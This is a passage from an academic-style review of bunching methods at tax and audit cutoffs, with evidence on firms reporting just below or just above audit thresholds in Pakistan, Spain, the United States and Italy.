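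$$\frac{\hat B}{\hat h_0(z^*)}\approx\frac{100}{100/10{,}000}=10{,}000 .$$

The cluster is as large as if every firm up to 10,000 above the cutoff had moved below it and no other firm had. Studies report this 10,000 as the average response across all firms near the cutoff, including those that would not move however close they were. The firms that did move lowered their figures by more. Taking each bin at its midpoint, they reduced them by an average of 22,000, from the 1,015,000 they would otherwise have reported to 993,000. The most responsive firms would have reported as much as 40,000 above the cutoff.

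### Firms that could gain by moving but stay

In the example, 60 firms remain in the first bin above the cutoff. The counts alone don't show why, but Pakistan's tax limits offer a way to find out. Someone who earned 505,000 rupees took home less than someone who earned 500,000, so nobody should have wanted to earn just over 500,000. The share of people who stayed in that range anyway, $a^*$, measures inattention and the difficulty of adjusting. Dividing the excess mass by $1-a^*$ gives the cluster that would form without these obstacles. If the first bin in the example were such a range, $a^*$ would be 60% and the cluster would grow from 100 firms to 250.

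At the four limits that Kleven and Waseem examined most closely, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed people in these ranges who did not report in even thousands stayed there. Without the obstacles, the clusters would have been two to seven times as large, and nearly the same size at all four limits. Many of those who stayed may have misunderstood the tax. Around 15–30% of people in these ranges entered an amount of tax that didn't match their declared income, compared with 5–10% of those just below the limits.

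An outsider can't identify such a range for an audit cutoff, because the cost of an audit differs between firms and may be close to zero for an honest one. Taxpayers can also look up a tax rate more easily than an audit rate. A small cluster at an audit cutoff may therefore mean that firms don't mind audits, can't easily adjust their figures, or don't know about the cutoff.

### When the safe side is above

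For a rule that audits low reports, the researcher looks for excess mass at and just above the cutoff and missing mass below it, but the two need not be equal. In the earlier example based on Di Gregorio and Paradisi's model, only 9 of the 24 or so firms at the cutoff had raised their reports from below it, leaving a gap there. The other 15 had lowered their reports from above. They left no gap beside the cutoff because firms with still higher incomes also lowered their reports and took their places. A researcher who widened the window downwards would therefore never find 24 missing firms.

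Waseem notes a milder version of this problem at the Pakistani limits. People who stay above a limit also face a higher tax rate on each further rupee and may earn less, which spreads some of the missing mass over the whole distribution. He considers the error minor because the rate change is small. At an audit cutoff, the corresponding error depends on how much the firms that stay on either side change their reports.

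### Other explanations for a cluster

Cutoffs tend to be round numbers, and people like to report round numbers. Self-employed Pakistanis often did so, reporting multiples of 50,000 more than multiples of 1,000, and especially annual incomes that were also round when divided by twelve. Kleven and Waseem add terms to the regression for each degree of roundness, estimated from round numbers with no tax limit. If 15 extra firms reported equally round turnovers elsewhere in the example, only 85 of the 100 extra firms at the cutoff could be attributed to the audit rule. Researchers can instead drop everyone who reports a round number, but this also removes people who moved exactly to the limit.

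Correcting for a preference for round numbers requires other numbers as round as the cutoff, and few are as round as 1,000,000. Data from years before the rule provide a better check, because a preference for round numbers should have produced the same cluster then. A change in the cutoff is also a better check, because a cluster caused by the rule should move with it.

A second rule at the same cutoff is a more serious problem. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) encountered it in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, which studies a US cutoff of $10 million in company assets. From 2004, ordinary corporations above the cutoff had to file Schedule M-3, a form explaining differences between the profit in their accounts and on their tax return. Their audit rates also jumped at the cutoff that year. A cluster appeared just below the cutoff in 2004,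 but either change could have caused it.

The researchers compared ordinary corporations with S corporations to separate the effect of audits from that of the form. S corporations, whose profits are taxed in the hands of their shareholders, had to file the same form from 2006 but faced very few audits. They did not cluster, which points to audits as the cause. The comparison is imperfect because firms may worry about what the form reveals mainly when an audit is likely to follow. Stronger evidence comes from changes over time. The cluster among ordinary corporations disappeared in 2009–2010, when the audit gap narrowed but the form was still compulsory.

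The same study could also examine a cutoff that moved. The tax authority's division for large businesses handled companies with at least $5 million in assets in 2000 and 2001, and raised the minimum to $10 million in 2002. Companies did not cluster at either figure in the years when it only determined which division handled them. Without data from those earlier years, a researcher might have attributed the later cluster to the division itself.

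None of these comparisons shows whether firms changed their reports or their activity, since a rule can cause both. One approach is to work out how large the real response could be. Pakistani companies paid either a tax on profits or a much lower tax on turnover, whichever was greater, and many reported profit margins close to the point where the two were equal. Waseem's thesis shows that crossing this point hardly changes the reward for producing more. If output responds with an elasticity of $\varepsilon$, production decisions move the margin by only about

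$$\Delta p\approx\frac{\tau_y^2}{\tau_\pi}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\tau_y$ is the turnover tax rate and $\tau_\pi$ the profit tax rate. With rates of 0.5% and 35% and an elasticity of one, that is 0.007 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the width of one bar in the thesis's histograms. A large cluster there must come mostly from misreported costs.

Audit cutoffs rarely allow such a clean calculation, because a firm can also avoid an audit by actually staying small. Timing is a better way to tell whether firms stayed small or only reported that they did. The Italian firms, for example, learned their cutoffs too late to change anything but their reports.

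Firms that close or split up cause a different problem. A firm with a turnover of 1,200,000 that splits into two firms of 600,000 each leaves the range above the cutoff without joining the cluster. If it splits into one firm of 990,000 and another of 210,000, it adds to the cluster but leaves a gap far outside the window. Either way, the excess and missing mass are no longer equal, as the method assumes, and the widening procedure can stop in the wrong place.

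Waseem argues that few people drop out from just above a limit. Someone who would have earned slightly more than the limit loses almost nothing by moving down to it, so dropping out makes sense only for people who were close to doing so anyway. Departures matter more further up, where moving down means giving up more. Ignoring them therefore has little effect on the estimate of the excess mass, but a larger effect on the estimate of how far the gap extends. Comparison with years before the rule again provides a check, because closures and splits should reduce the number of firms well beyond the end of the gap.

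### The assumed shape inside the window

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, question how a cluster is measured, while the checks so far concern its cause. A polynomial may fit the counts outside the window perfectly and still be wrong inside it, where nobody can observe the counterfactual distribution.

The straight line in the worked example gives counterfactual counts of 104, 102, 100, 98, 96 and 94 inside the window. A curve with a hump and then a dip, giving 115, 120, 104, 90, 81 and 84, fits the counts outside the window equally well. With this curve, the excess and missing mass are still equal, but each is 71 firms instead of 100, and the average response falls from 10,000 to about 6,300. To remove the cluster, the counterfactual would have to drop from 182 firms to 60 exactly at the cutoff. Concluding that some firms responded therefore requires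 only the assumption that the distribution is reasonably smooth, but the estimated size of the response depends on which smooth distribution the researcher assumes.

The criticism is most damaging at a kink, a point where the tax on each further unit rises but the total tax doesn't jump. People from higher up move down and fill the space left by those who moved to the kink, so no gap remains to show how far anyone moved. Blomquist and Newey proved in 2017 that almost any strength of response can then fit the same data. A jump in the total tax is more informative. If everyone responds perfectly, it leaves an empty range just above it, and Bertanha and colleagues show that researchers can calculate the strength of the response from the point where reports resume, without assuming a shape for the distribution. The result still relies on a model of people's preferences and on the range being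 empty. The range was not empty in Pakistan, and it is unlikely to be empty at most real audit cutoffs.

For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues propose replacing the assumed curve with a limit on how steep it can be. Suppose a cluster contains $B$ firms, and the density is $f$ firms per bin at both ends of the hidden stretch they came from. If the density can change by at most $m$ firms from one bin to the next, the length of that stretch in bins lies between

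$$\frac{2\left(\sqrt{f^2+mB}-f\right)}{m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2\left(f-\sqrt{f^2-mB}\right)}{m}.$$

The lower bound comes from the steepest permitted hump in the density, which packs the firms into a short stretch, and the upper bound comes from the deepest permitted dip. With 100 firms in the cluster, 100 firms per bin at each end of the stretch and a slope limit of 2, the stretch is between 0.995 and 1.005 bins long. A limit of 50 widens the range to 0.90–1.17 bins. At limits of 100 or more there is no upper bound, because the density could fall to zero inside the stretch. Researchers cannot determine the right limit from the data, but the steepest slope outside the cluster is a sensible starting point.

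Bertanha and colleagues also use personal characteristics to predict where the people in a cluster would otherwise have reported. They tried their methods on a US tax credit for low earners. For self-employed married people, the conventional estimate of the elasticity of reported income was 0.77, meaning that reported income rises by 0.77% when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The new methods gave 0.55 with personal characteristics, and a lower bound of 0.48 under a conservative limit on the slope. The difference is large enough to raise the best top tax rate in a standard calculation from 37% to 48%. For unmarried self-employed people, the method mattered much less. Bertanha and colleagues recommend running all the methods and trusting results that hardly change from one to another.

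Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* replaces the polynomial with weaker assumptions about the density's shape. If the density only falls beyond the cutoff, as it often does among large incomes, the usual calculation gives a lower bound on the response, because the same number of firms must have come from further away when the distribution is thinner. A condition called bi-log-concavity can also give an upper bound. It requires the logarithms of two curves, the share of reports below each value and the share above it, to bend downwards, which rules out very sharp spikes and dips.

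Researchers can test this condition on a reference distribution, such as reports from before the rule or from a place without it. Goff collected the published graphs from 27 papers, two thirds of which showed such a comparison. The condition appeared to hold by eye in nearly all of them. Formal tests rejected it in a substantial minority, though often by small margins and mainly for non-monetary figures. The bounds also widen when the cluster is spread over several bins, as in the worked example.

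For audit cutoffs, the criticism most weakens claims about how far firms move to avoid an audit, such as how much turnover a typical firm hides or gives up. Evidence that a cluster exists is much less affected, especially if the distribution was smooth at the same place in earlier years. Comparisons of cluster size between years are also more reliable than any single estimate, because an error in the assumed shape largely cancels out if the underlying distribution stays the same.

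## Tax records: firms that stay below the size at which audits increase

Spain and the United States both monitor companies more closely above a certain size, and in both countries companies have bunched just below it. In the Spanish data, the bunching lasted at least thirteen years and there are signs of false reporting. The US data include audits, so researchers can check whether bunching grows and shrinks with the difference in audit rates above and below the cutoff.

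### The cluster below €6 million in Spain

Spain's tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995. The unit monitors companies with annual revenue above €6.01 million and has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. Reporting duties don't change at the cutoff. For example, companies of every size have to list their transactions with suppliers and customers, and auditors check trading partners' lists against each other for discrepancies. A company that stays below the cutoff therefore files the same information, but there are fewer auditors per company to check it.

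Companies report each year's revenue the following January. If it exceeds the cutoff, the unit takes over their tax returns for that year. The cutoff stayed the same from 1995 to 2007, so companies could plan their sales around it. After the year ended, they could also adjust the revenue figure they reported.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found substantial bunching of Spanish companies below the cutoff. They used the accounts that companies must file with the commercial registry, as compiled by Spain's central bank. The sample contains 285,570 annual observations from 1995 to 2007, for companies with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. The data cover 61% to 86% of companies of roughly this size, depending on the year.

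In the final estimates in the online appendix to *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2017), the number of extra companies just below the cutoff is about twice the number that a €60,000 band of revenue would normally contain. This implies that companies near the cutoff reduced their reported revenue by an average of €121,000, or 2%. About two thirds of the companies expected just above the cutoff were still there, so many did not respond at all. Allowing for these raises the estimated cut to €382,000, or 6.4% of revenue. The shortage of companies above the cutoff ends at €6.53 million, so the most responsive companies cut their reported revenue by about €520,000, or 8.7%.

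These amounts depend on how much of the distribution the researchers leave out when they fit the counterfactual. Other reasonable choices give an average cut between €106,000 and €151,000 and a largest cut between €370,000 and €700,000. All versions of the research show a clear cluster, but the average cut was €94,000 in a draft of *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) and €101,000 in their still earlier paper, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, which covered a shorter period.

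The pure theory predicted that auditing only high reports would lead everyone to report zero. Spanish companies lowered their reported revenue by only a few percent, as one would expect if hiding revenue is costly and customers' records limit how much a company can plausibly hide.

### Could something else explain the Spanish cluster?

The data begin in the year the unit opened, so there is no earlier distribution for comparison. A tax break for small companies provides a partial substitute. Companies below a revenue limit paid 30% instead of 35% on roughly their first €90,000 of profit, and the government raised this limit several times, from €1.5 million in 1999 to €8 million in 2005. The limit matched the unit's cutoff only in 2004. In every other year, companies did not cluster below the limit, even when it was a round figure such as €3 million or €5 million. This makes it unlikely that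 either the tax break or a preference for round numbers produced the cluster at €6 million.

Staying below the limit for the tax break saved a company at most about €4,500 a year, or €6,000 from 2005. Companies did not adjust their revenue to get this saving but did adjust it to avoid the unit, which suggests that they expected monitoring to cost them more. But the limit for the tax break kept moving, so companies may have found it harder to plan for.

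Two groups of companies complicate the estimate. The unit monitors exporters that claim refunds of value-added tax (VAT) regardless of their revenue, so the cutoff gives them no reason to stay small. The data don't identify these exporters, and including them probably makes the measured response too small. Navarre and the Basque Country have their own tax authorities, and the national unit monitors only those local companies that earn more than 75% of their revenue elsewhere in Spain. Companies in the two regions also showed modest bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could not tell which of these companies the unit would monitor, so they left both regions out of the main analysis.

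### Stronger bunching where sales leave a paper trail

Extra auditors are of little use if they have nothing to check a company's accounts against. When a wholesaler sells to a shop, the shop records the purchase and claims a VAT credit for it, so an auditor can compare the two companies' accounts. A restaurant's cash sales may leave no record except its own. Extra auditors should therefore be more likely to catch underreporting by companies that sell to other businesses.

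Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez divided companies into 16 sectors and compared each sector's average cut in revenue with the share of its sales that went to final consumers. The average cut was €203,000 in specialised construction, €154,000 in metal manufacturing and €138,000 in wholesale trade, but €95,000 in restaurants and hotels and €81,000 in retail. On the fitted line, a sector that sells only to businesses would have an average cut €72,000 larger than one that sells only to consumers (standard error €27,000). The number of employees and the value of fixed assets did not predict a sector's average cut.

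The paper concludes that auditors and paper trails make each other more effective. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only 16 sectors, and the share of consumer sales explains only 29% of the variation between them. The lowest response, €77,000, was in a sector that includes the wholesale trade in motor vehicles. Sales to businesses may also make it easier to avoid the unit, as well as more worthwhile. A company that sends a few large invoices to other businesses can get below the cutoff by dating one of them in January, while a restaurant would have to alter hundreds of small bills.

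### Why a limit on assets isolates the wish to avoid audits

A Spanish company that hides revenue to stay below the cutoff also reduces its tax bill, and it may already have been hiding some revenue. This makes it hard to tell how much of the clustering comes from avoiding auditors and how much from saving tax. DeBacker and colleagues study a US cutoff of $10 million in total assets. Companies pay tax on their profits, so reporting fewer assets does not directly reduce their tax. It can also hurt a company if lenders use the tax return to judge its creditworthiness. In their model, companies understate their assets only if a cutoff gives them a reason to.

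The data include confidential audit records and the tax returns of all ordinary corporations from 2000 to 2010, with 129,703 annual observations of companies with assets between $7 million and $13 million. Most of the companies near the cutoff are privately held and do little business abroad. Over the whole period, the tax authority audited 6% of the companies in the lower half of this range and 15% of those in the upper half, although the two groups had similar returns on assets, effective tax rates and industries.

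The audit gap at the cutoff rose from 7.5 percentage points in 2002–03 to 13.7 points in 2004–05. Companies near the cutoff showed no bunching in the first period, but in the second they cut their reported assets by an average of about $0.5 million, or 5%. The table gives the figures for each year, but the standard errors are large, so small differences between years mean little.

| Tax year | Audit gap (percentage points) | Average cut in reported assets ($ million) | Standard error |
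|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.6 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2001 | 6.0 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2002 | 5.4 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2003 | 9.7 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| 2004 | 17.0 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2006 | 6.9 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2007 | 13.1 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 2008 | 14.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2009 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 2010 | 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The correlation between the audit gap and the average cut is about 0.7 across the eleven years. As in Spain, the amounts depend on the window. Starting it at $9.85 million instead of $9.7 million reduces the estimate for 2004–05 from about $0.51 million to $0.34 million, but the cluster remains statistically significant.

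### Separating audits from the new form

The Schedule M-3 disclosure form was introduced in the same year that the audit gap widened, so the most informative years are 2004 to 2010, when the form was compulsory. The correlation in those years is slightly higher, at nearly 0.8. When the gap fell to 4–5 points in 2009 and 2010, the cluster was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

S corporations, which had to file the form starting in 2006, are the other comparison group. The authority audited fewer than 5% of them, and the audit rate did not jump at $10 million.

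| Years | Ordinary corporations: audit gap | Ordinary corporations: average cut ($ million) | S corporations: audit gap | S corporations: average cut ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 7.5 | −0.09 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| 2004–05 | 13.7 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2006–07 | 10.0 | 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2008–09 | 9.2 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 2010–11 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

In 2006–07, the estimate for S corporations was $0.10 million with a standard error of $0.08 million, which is not clearly different from zero. It is also not clearly different from the estimate for ordinary corporations, since the two differ by $0.20 million with a standard error of about $0.13 million. The comparison supports the audit explanation but could not establish it alone.

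### Results that do not fit the audit explanation

Companies did not bunch in 2002–03, despite an audit gap of 7.5 points. DeBacker and colleagues summarise their findings as a 0.37% cut in reported assets for each additional point of audit gap. This figure is the 5% cut of 2004–05 divided by that period's gap of 13.7 points. At that rate, the average cut in 2002–03 should have been about $280,000. The estimated cut was slightly below zero, with a standard error of $113,000, so a cut of $280,000 is very unlikely.

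A small gap probably does not explain the lack of bunching, even if managing a company's assets around a limit takes a fixed amount of effort. Companies did not bunch in 2003, when the gap was 9.7 points, but they bunched more in 2005, when it was 10.6 points, than in any other year. They apparently still bunched in 2006, when the gap was only 6.9 points.

Companies may instead have been unaware of the gap in 2002–03. Every March, the tax authority publishes audit rates for groups of companies by size, and one group ends at $10 million. These figures describe the previous fiscal year and do not show how sharply the rate jumps at the boundary. Slow learning would explain why companies did not respond in 2003, but it makes the sudden response in 2004 harder to explain, because companies had to settle their 2004 figures before published statistics could show how often the authority would audit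 those returns. Even the authority's staff told DeBacker and colleagues they were unsure why the audit rate had jumped.

These facts would fit together if the new form served as a warning. Its title stated the $10 million limit, so anyone who had to prepare it would learn the cutoff and might expect closer attention above it. The form would then have contributed to the cluster in 2004, mainly by making companies expect audits. S corporations had less reason to expect them, which could explain why they responded less when the form began to apply to them in 2006. This is a conjecture, but something other than the audit gap must have changed between 2003 and 2005, and the form is the obvious candidate.

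The S corporations' result for 2008–09 is also hard to explain. Their average cut was $0.28 million, with a standard error of $0.11 million, although their audit gap was only 1.4 points. DeBacker and colleagues note that this was the largest gap S corporations faced in any period. But ordinary corporations did not respond to a gap more than twice as large in 2000, and in 2008–09 they bunched no more than S corporations did, despite a gap of 9.2 points. The authority expanded part of the form in 2008, but if that had caused the cluster among S corporations, the cluster should have lasted into 2010–11, and it didn't. The result could also be due to chance, since even if S corporations never responded, one of the six two-year estimates would be this far from zero about 7% of the time.

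The cluster among ordinary corporations may not have disappeared for good either. The estimate for 2010 alone is $0.07 million, but the estimate for 2010 and 2011 together is $0.28 million and statistically significant. In every other pair of years, the combined estimate is close to the average of the two annual ones. If that holds here, the average cut in 2011 was almost $0.5 million, about as large as in 2004, even though the audit gap was less than 4 points. Companies used to staying small might not have noticed that the risk had fallen, but then the cluster should have appeared in 2010 as well.

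The US evidence therefore supports a link between the audit gap and bunching, but it does not show that a given gap produces a consistent amount of bunching. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that differences in audit gaps could explain why companies bunch in Spain but not at a similar cutoff in Jamaica. However, a large gap does not always lead to bunching. *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms* found none in Germany despite considerable jumps in audit intensity.

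### What avoiding an audit is worth

DeBacker and colleagues estimate the cost of an audit from the time it takes. A tax officer typically spends 67 hours on a company with assets of around $10 million. If the company spends as many hours and values each at $100, the audit costs it $6,700. Audits of companies this size also add about $50,000 to the tax bill on average, for a total of $56,700. The audit gap averaged roughly 10 points from 2004 to 2007, so staying below the cutoff was worth about

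$$0.10\times(\$50{,}000+\$6{,}700)=\$5{,}670$$

a year.

Almost 90% of this amount comes from additional tax. A company whose return contained no errors would save only the time, which is worth $670 a year on the same assumptions. The hourly cost is a guess, and the authors call their estimate of the hours conservative. Even if the time cost were five times as high, such a company would gain only $3,350. Either many of the companies that moved expected an audit to increase their tax, or they found audits more unpleasant than these figures reflect.

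The benefit also looks small compared with the response. A company that keeps its assets $500,000 lower than it otherwise would to save $5,670 comes out ahead only if those assets would have earned less than about 1.1% a year more than they cost to finance. Giving up a profitable investment would therefore rarely be worthwhile. Using spare cash to repay a loan just before year-end would cost much less, and it reduces total assets without false reporting or lost output. Companies may therefore have had cheap ways to get below the limit that are not clearly either a reporting response or a real one.

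### Hiding income or only avoiding scrutiny

The Spanish study uses companies' reported spending on materials and wages to provide evidence that those below the cutoff evade tax. The US study shows that companies wanted to avoid audits, but not that they had income to hide.

A hypothetical company has revenue of €6.3 million and spends €4.9 million of it on materials (78%) and €0.7 million on wages (11%). If it hides €0.3 million of revenue but reports its costs truthfully, both costs rise as shares of reported revenue, to 82% and 12%. If it also invents €0.1 million of purchases and pays €0.1 million of wages off the books, it reports 83% for materials and only 10% for wages. Invented purchases reduce its VAT and its tax on profits. Hidden wages reduce social security contributions and help it avoid the costs of employment regulation, though it can no longer deduct those wages from its profits.

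Companies that stay below the cutoff by selling less would instead need less of both materials and labour for each euro of revenue. This is because, in Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's model, they are more productive than the other companies below the cutoff. The table shows how average costs just below the cutoff would compare with those just above it under each response.

| How companies get below the cutoff | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
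|---|---|---|
| Selling less | Lower | Lower |
| Hiding revenue | Higher | Higher |
| Hiding revenue, inventing purchases and hiding wages | Higher | Lower |
| What the data show | Higher | Lower |

The pattern fits false reporting of both revenue and costs, and it rules out companies merely selling less. It does not prove that every company in the cluster was evading tax. Purchased services count as materials, so a company that relies on subcontractors would report high spending on materials and low wages. If such companies found it easier to stay below the cutoff, honest reporting could produce the same pattern. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined whether the companies in the cluster simply used less labour and concluded that this did not explain the result, but they do not treat the jumps as causal estimates.

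Their comparison of taxable profits is more persuasive because it covers more than the companies that moved below the cutoff. Companies below the cutoff reported average taxable profits of about 5% of revenue, and companies above it about 6%. The difference remained well away from the cutoff, where bunching could not have caused it. For a company with revenue of €6 million, one percentage point is €60,000 of profit, or €21,000 in tax at the standard rate of 35%. The bases for VAT and social security contributions also jumped above the cutoff. Most likely, the unit made companies report more of their earnings, while smaller companies were still hiding some of theirs. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that Spain would gain substantially from extending the stricter monitoring to smaller businesses.

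DeBacker and colleagues looked for signs of evasion in effective tax rates, the share of its income that a company paid in tax. If companies stayed below $10 million to claim doubtful deductions more safely, those below the cutoff should have had lower rates. Rates did not jump at the cutoff in either 2002–03 or 2004–05, when the audit gap was larger. DeBacker and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that companies stayed small to be more aggressive about tax.

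But the measure would miss simple forms of evasion. It uses income from the tax return, with a few deductions such as interest and depreciation added back. If a company earns $1 million but reports $800,000, the hidden $200,000 is missing from both the tax and the income, so its effective rate looks the same as an honest company's. The test is therefore evidence against heavier use of certain deductions below the cutoff, but it provides little evidence about unreported sales.

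DeBacker and colleagues also tested whether companies really had fewer assets or only reported fewer. A company that hides assets but reports its full profit will appear to earn an unusually high return on them. Companies in the cluster did not, which the researchers interpret as tentative evidence that they really had fewer assets. But a company with $10 million in assets and a profit of $770,000, the average for this size range, would raise its apparent return only from 7.7% to 8.1% by hiding $500,000 of those assets. That difference could easily go unnoticed among companies whose profits vary widely. The data also did not include intangible assets such as patents, which are among the easiest to misstate.

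A comparison over several years suggests that companies below the cutoff grew more slowly. The researchers followed ordinary and S corporations that had between $8 million and $12 million in assets in 2003. After 2004, companies that started below the cutoff fell behind those that started above it by $980,000 more among ordinary corporations than among S corporations. This difference kept widening until 2010, which a one-off change in reporting could hardly explain. However, in the same calculation, ordinary corporations above the cutoff grew by almost $1.9 million more than S corporations above it, so some of the $980,000 may reflect rapid growth among the larger companies rather than restraint among the smaller ones.

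## Tax records: firms that report just enough to avoid an audit

The Spanish and US companies lowered their figures to avoid auditors. In Italy, Greece and Hungary, the rule for small businesses worked the other way, and reporting too little raised their risk of an audit. Many businesses in all three countries reported just enough to avoid that higher risk. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the government gained, because a firm can reach the cutoff by reporting either more or less than it otherwise would.

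### Italy: a separate cutoff for every firm

Italy introduced its Sector Studies in 1998 for businesses and self-employed people with revenue of up to €5.2 million. For each line of business, a publicly owned company used past declarations to estimate how much revenue a firm should have, given its costs, staff, equipment and premises. If a firm declared less than this presumed revenue, the tax agency had a legal reason to open an assessment. The agency could still audit firms that declared enough, but it needed other grounds.

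Between February and May, the agency released a free program called Gerico that calculated a firm's presumed revenue. A firm entered its data for the previous year, saw the result and could change its declaration before filing in June or September. Google searches for "gerico" in Italy peaked in those two months. A firm whose declared revenue fell short of the presumed figure could add a voluntary adjustment when it filed.

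Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori obtained almost 26.7 million of these files, which 4.7 million businesses submitted for 2007 to 2016. The data include every filer up to 2010 and, after that, only businesses that had filed every year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the businesses were far smaller than the companies in the Spanish and US studies. Half of the files for 2007–2010 reported revenue below about €65,000, and almost two thirds came from sole traders and self-employed professionals.

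The number of files spikes in the first percentage point above presumed revenue. The excess there was 9.56 times the number of files expected in that band under the counterfactual distribution (standard error 0.61). This is equivalent to every firm that would have fallen short by up to 9.56% moving up to its cutoff. The equivalent distance was about 2% of revenue in Spain and 5% of assets in the United States when bunching there was strongest. The Italian distance was €7,034 in a separate estimate.

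A preference for round numbers can't explain the spike, because each firm had its own cutoff. Other tax benefits are also an unlikely explanation, because crossing the cutoff brought no substantial benefit apart from the lower audit risk. Accurate predictions would place many reports close to presumed revenue, but those reports would form a smooth hump on both sides of it, not a spike that starts exactly at the cutoff.

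Di Gregorio and colleagues fitted their counterfactual curve to firms well above the cutoff, which faced the lower audit risk, so the curve represents a world in which every firm faced that lower risk. In their model, all the firms in the cluster would have declared less there. The cluster therefore counts as extra revenue by construction, equal to 1.13% of average reported revenue. We can't tell from this figure whether the rule did better than the same number of audits spread evenly over all firms would have.

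### Why the Italian cluster points to hidden revenue

The model predicts more bunching where evasion is easier or taxes are higher. To test the first prediction, Di Gregorio and colleagues compared bunching across 110 provinces with twelve measures of local evasion. The measures included unpaid television licences, unregistered buildings and 620,000 anonymous complaints that customers made on a website about things like missing receipts. All twelve correlated positively with bunching, most of them significantly. A province one standard deviation higher on an index of the official measures had bunching half a standard deviation higher.

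Bunching was also stronger among self-employed people, who keep simpler accounts than corporations do, and in areas where more businesses declared no revenue. The model predicts this second pattern if hiding income is easy in those areas. The evidence on tax rates is weaker. Bunching was higher where municipalities added a larger surcharge to income tax, but the surcharges were below one percentage point, and the estimated effect (0.75, with a standard error of 0.41) could be due to chance.

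Italian businesses that sold only to consumers had a bunching estimate about 5 points higher than those that sold only to other businesses. The average estimate was slightly above 9. (The paper's introduction states the reverse, but its regression is clear about which group bunched more.) In Spain, bunching was stronger among companies that sold to other businesses. The two results are compatible because Spanish companies were avoiding auditors, who are most effective when they can compare two sets of accounts, while Italian firms were adding revenue to their declarations. A restaurant with many unrecorded sales had more to add than a supplier whose customers had already documented its sales.

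The cluster mostly reflects changes in what firms reported rather than in what they sold. Each year's version of Gerico came out after the business year had ended, but the formula for a sector's presumed revenue normally stayed the same for three years, so a firm could have used an old version to plan its sales. If many firms had done so, bunching should have grown in the second and third years of each formula, but it didn't.

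A firm that raises its reported revenue to avoid an audit wasn't necessarily hiding sales. An honest shopkeeper who had a bad year could report an extra €2,000 of revenue that never existed. The model excludes this case because firms in it never declare more than they earn. The correlations with evasion suggest that hidden revenue was common, but they can't show how many firms overpaid.

Firms could also lower the cutoff, for instance by leaving an employee off the form, which reduced the revenue they had to report. The Sector Studies checked whether a firm's accounting indicators fell within acceptable ranges for its sector, which limited this practice but didn't rule it out.

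### The reform that widened the audit gap

From 2011, the government offered more protection to firms that declared their presumed revenue and kept their indicators within the acceptable ranges. These firms had already been safe from audits that reconstruct income by inference, but only if the undeclared amount was no more than 40% of revenue and no more than €50,000. The reform removed those limits. It also restricted audits based on an indirect estimate of a taxpayer's income and gave the agency one year less to open a case. The government also encouraged the agency to look harder at firms that didn't comply.

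The new rules reached different sectors at different times, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare sectors that had joined with those that had not. They followed businesses that filed every year from 2007 to 2016 in 155 sectors. Of these sectors, 54 had joined in 2011, 113 by 2013, 153 by 2014 and all by 2015.

The researchers grouped firms by how far their declared revenue was from presumed revenue in the year before their sector joined. Firms that had declared too little then raised their figures relative to presumed revenue, and many that had declared more than they needed to lowered theirs. This is direct evidence for the two opposite movements in the theory, which can't be seen in a single year's cluster.

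On balance, businesses declared more. Their reported revenue was 2.4% higher than in the comparison sectors in the first year and 20.4% higher by the sixth, with an average of about 12% over the period. Gross profits, which are closer to what the government taxes, were 16.2% higher on average over the six years. The cumulative gain was about €33,700 of taxable profit per business.

### From the reform to the original rule

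A wider audit gap raised declarations, but this does not show that the original, narrower gap was better than none. Every sector had a cutoff, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could not compare the two directly. They instead used their test for declared incomes, which assumes that each widening of the gap adds less than the one before.

If the original gap in audit chances was 5 percentage points, and the reform widened it to 8 and raised declared income by 3 per firm, then the reform added 1 for each extra point. Since the first 5 points must have added at least 1 each, the original rule raised declared income by at least 5 compared with equal audit chances. The actual calculation shows only that there was a gain, not how large it was, because the researchers inferred the wider gap from the terms of the law rather than from audit counts.

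Two of the test's conditions, that audits are scarce and that incomes don't thin out too quickly above the cutoff, seem reasonable for small Italian businesses. The second holds, for example, if true incomes follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff and firms hide less than one standard deviation of income. Another condition, a limit on how far the audit chance may rise below the cutoff, is harder to check without audit records. If 60% of firms would report below the cutoff under equal audit chances, the rise there must be less than two thirds of the fall above it. A reform that promised leniency to some firms and scrutiny to others could have changed the two audit chances by similar amounts, and the promise may have changed firms' beliefs more than it changed actual audits. Firms that overestimate the audit risk under a secret rule may also declare more than the model assumes.

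The conclusion also requires that the reform caused the rise in declarations, and the evidence for this is weaker for later years. Every sector in the comparison had joined by 2015, so there were no untreated sectors to compare against when estimating effects for the fifth and sixth years. The researchers repeated the analysis with a method designed to avoid known problems in such comparisons and found a similar pattern. However, this method could produce estimates only for the first four years, and by 2014 only two sectors had not yet joined.

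### Why reported costs rose too

Reported costs rose almost exactly in step with revenue, from 2% above the comparison sectors in the first year to 20.7% above in the sixth. In 2010, the businesses that filed every year reported average revenue of about €235,500 and gross profit of €42,100. At those averages, 12% more revenue is about €28,300 and 16.2% more gross profit is about €6,800, so higher reported costs offset roughly three quarters of the extra revenue.

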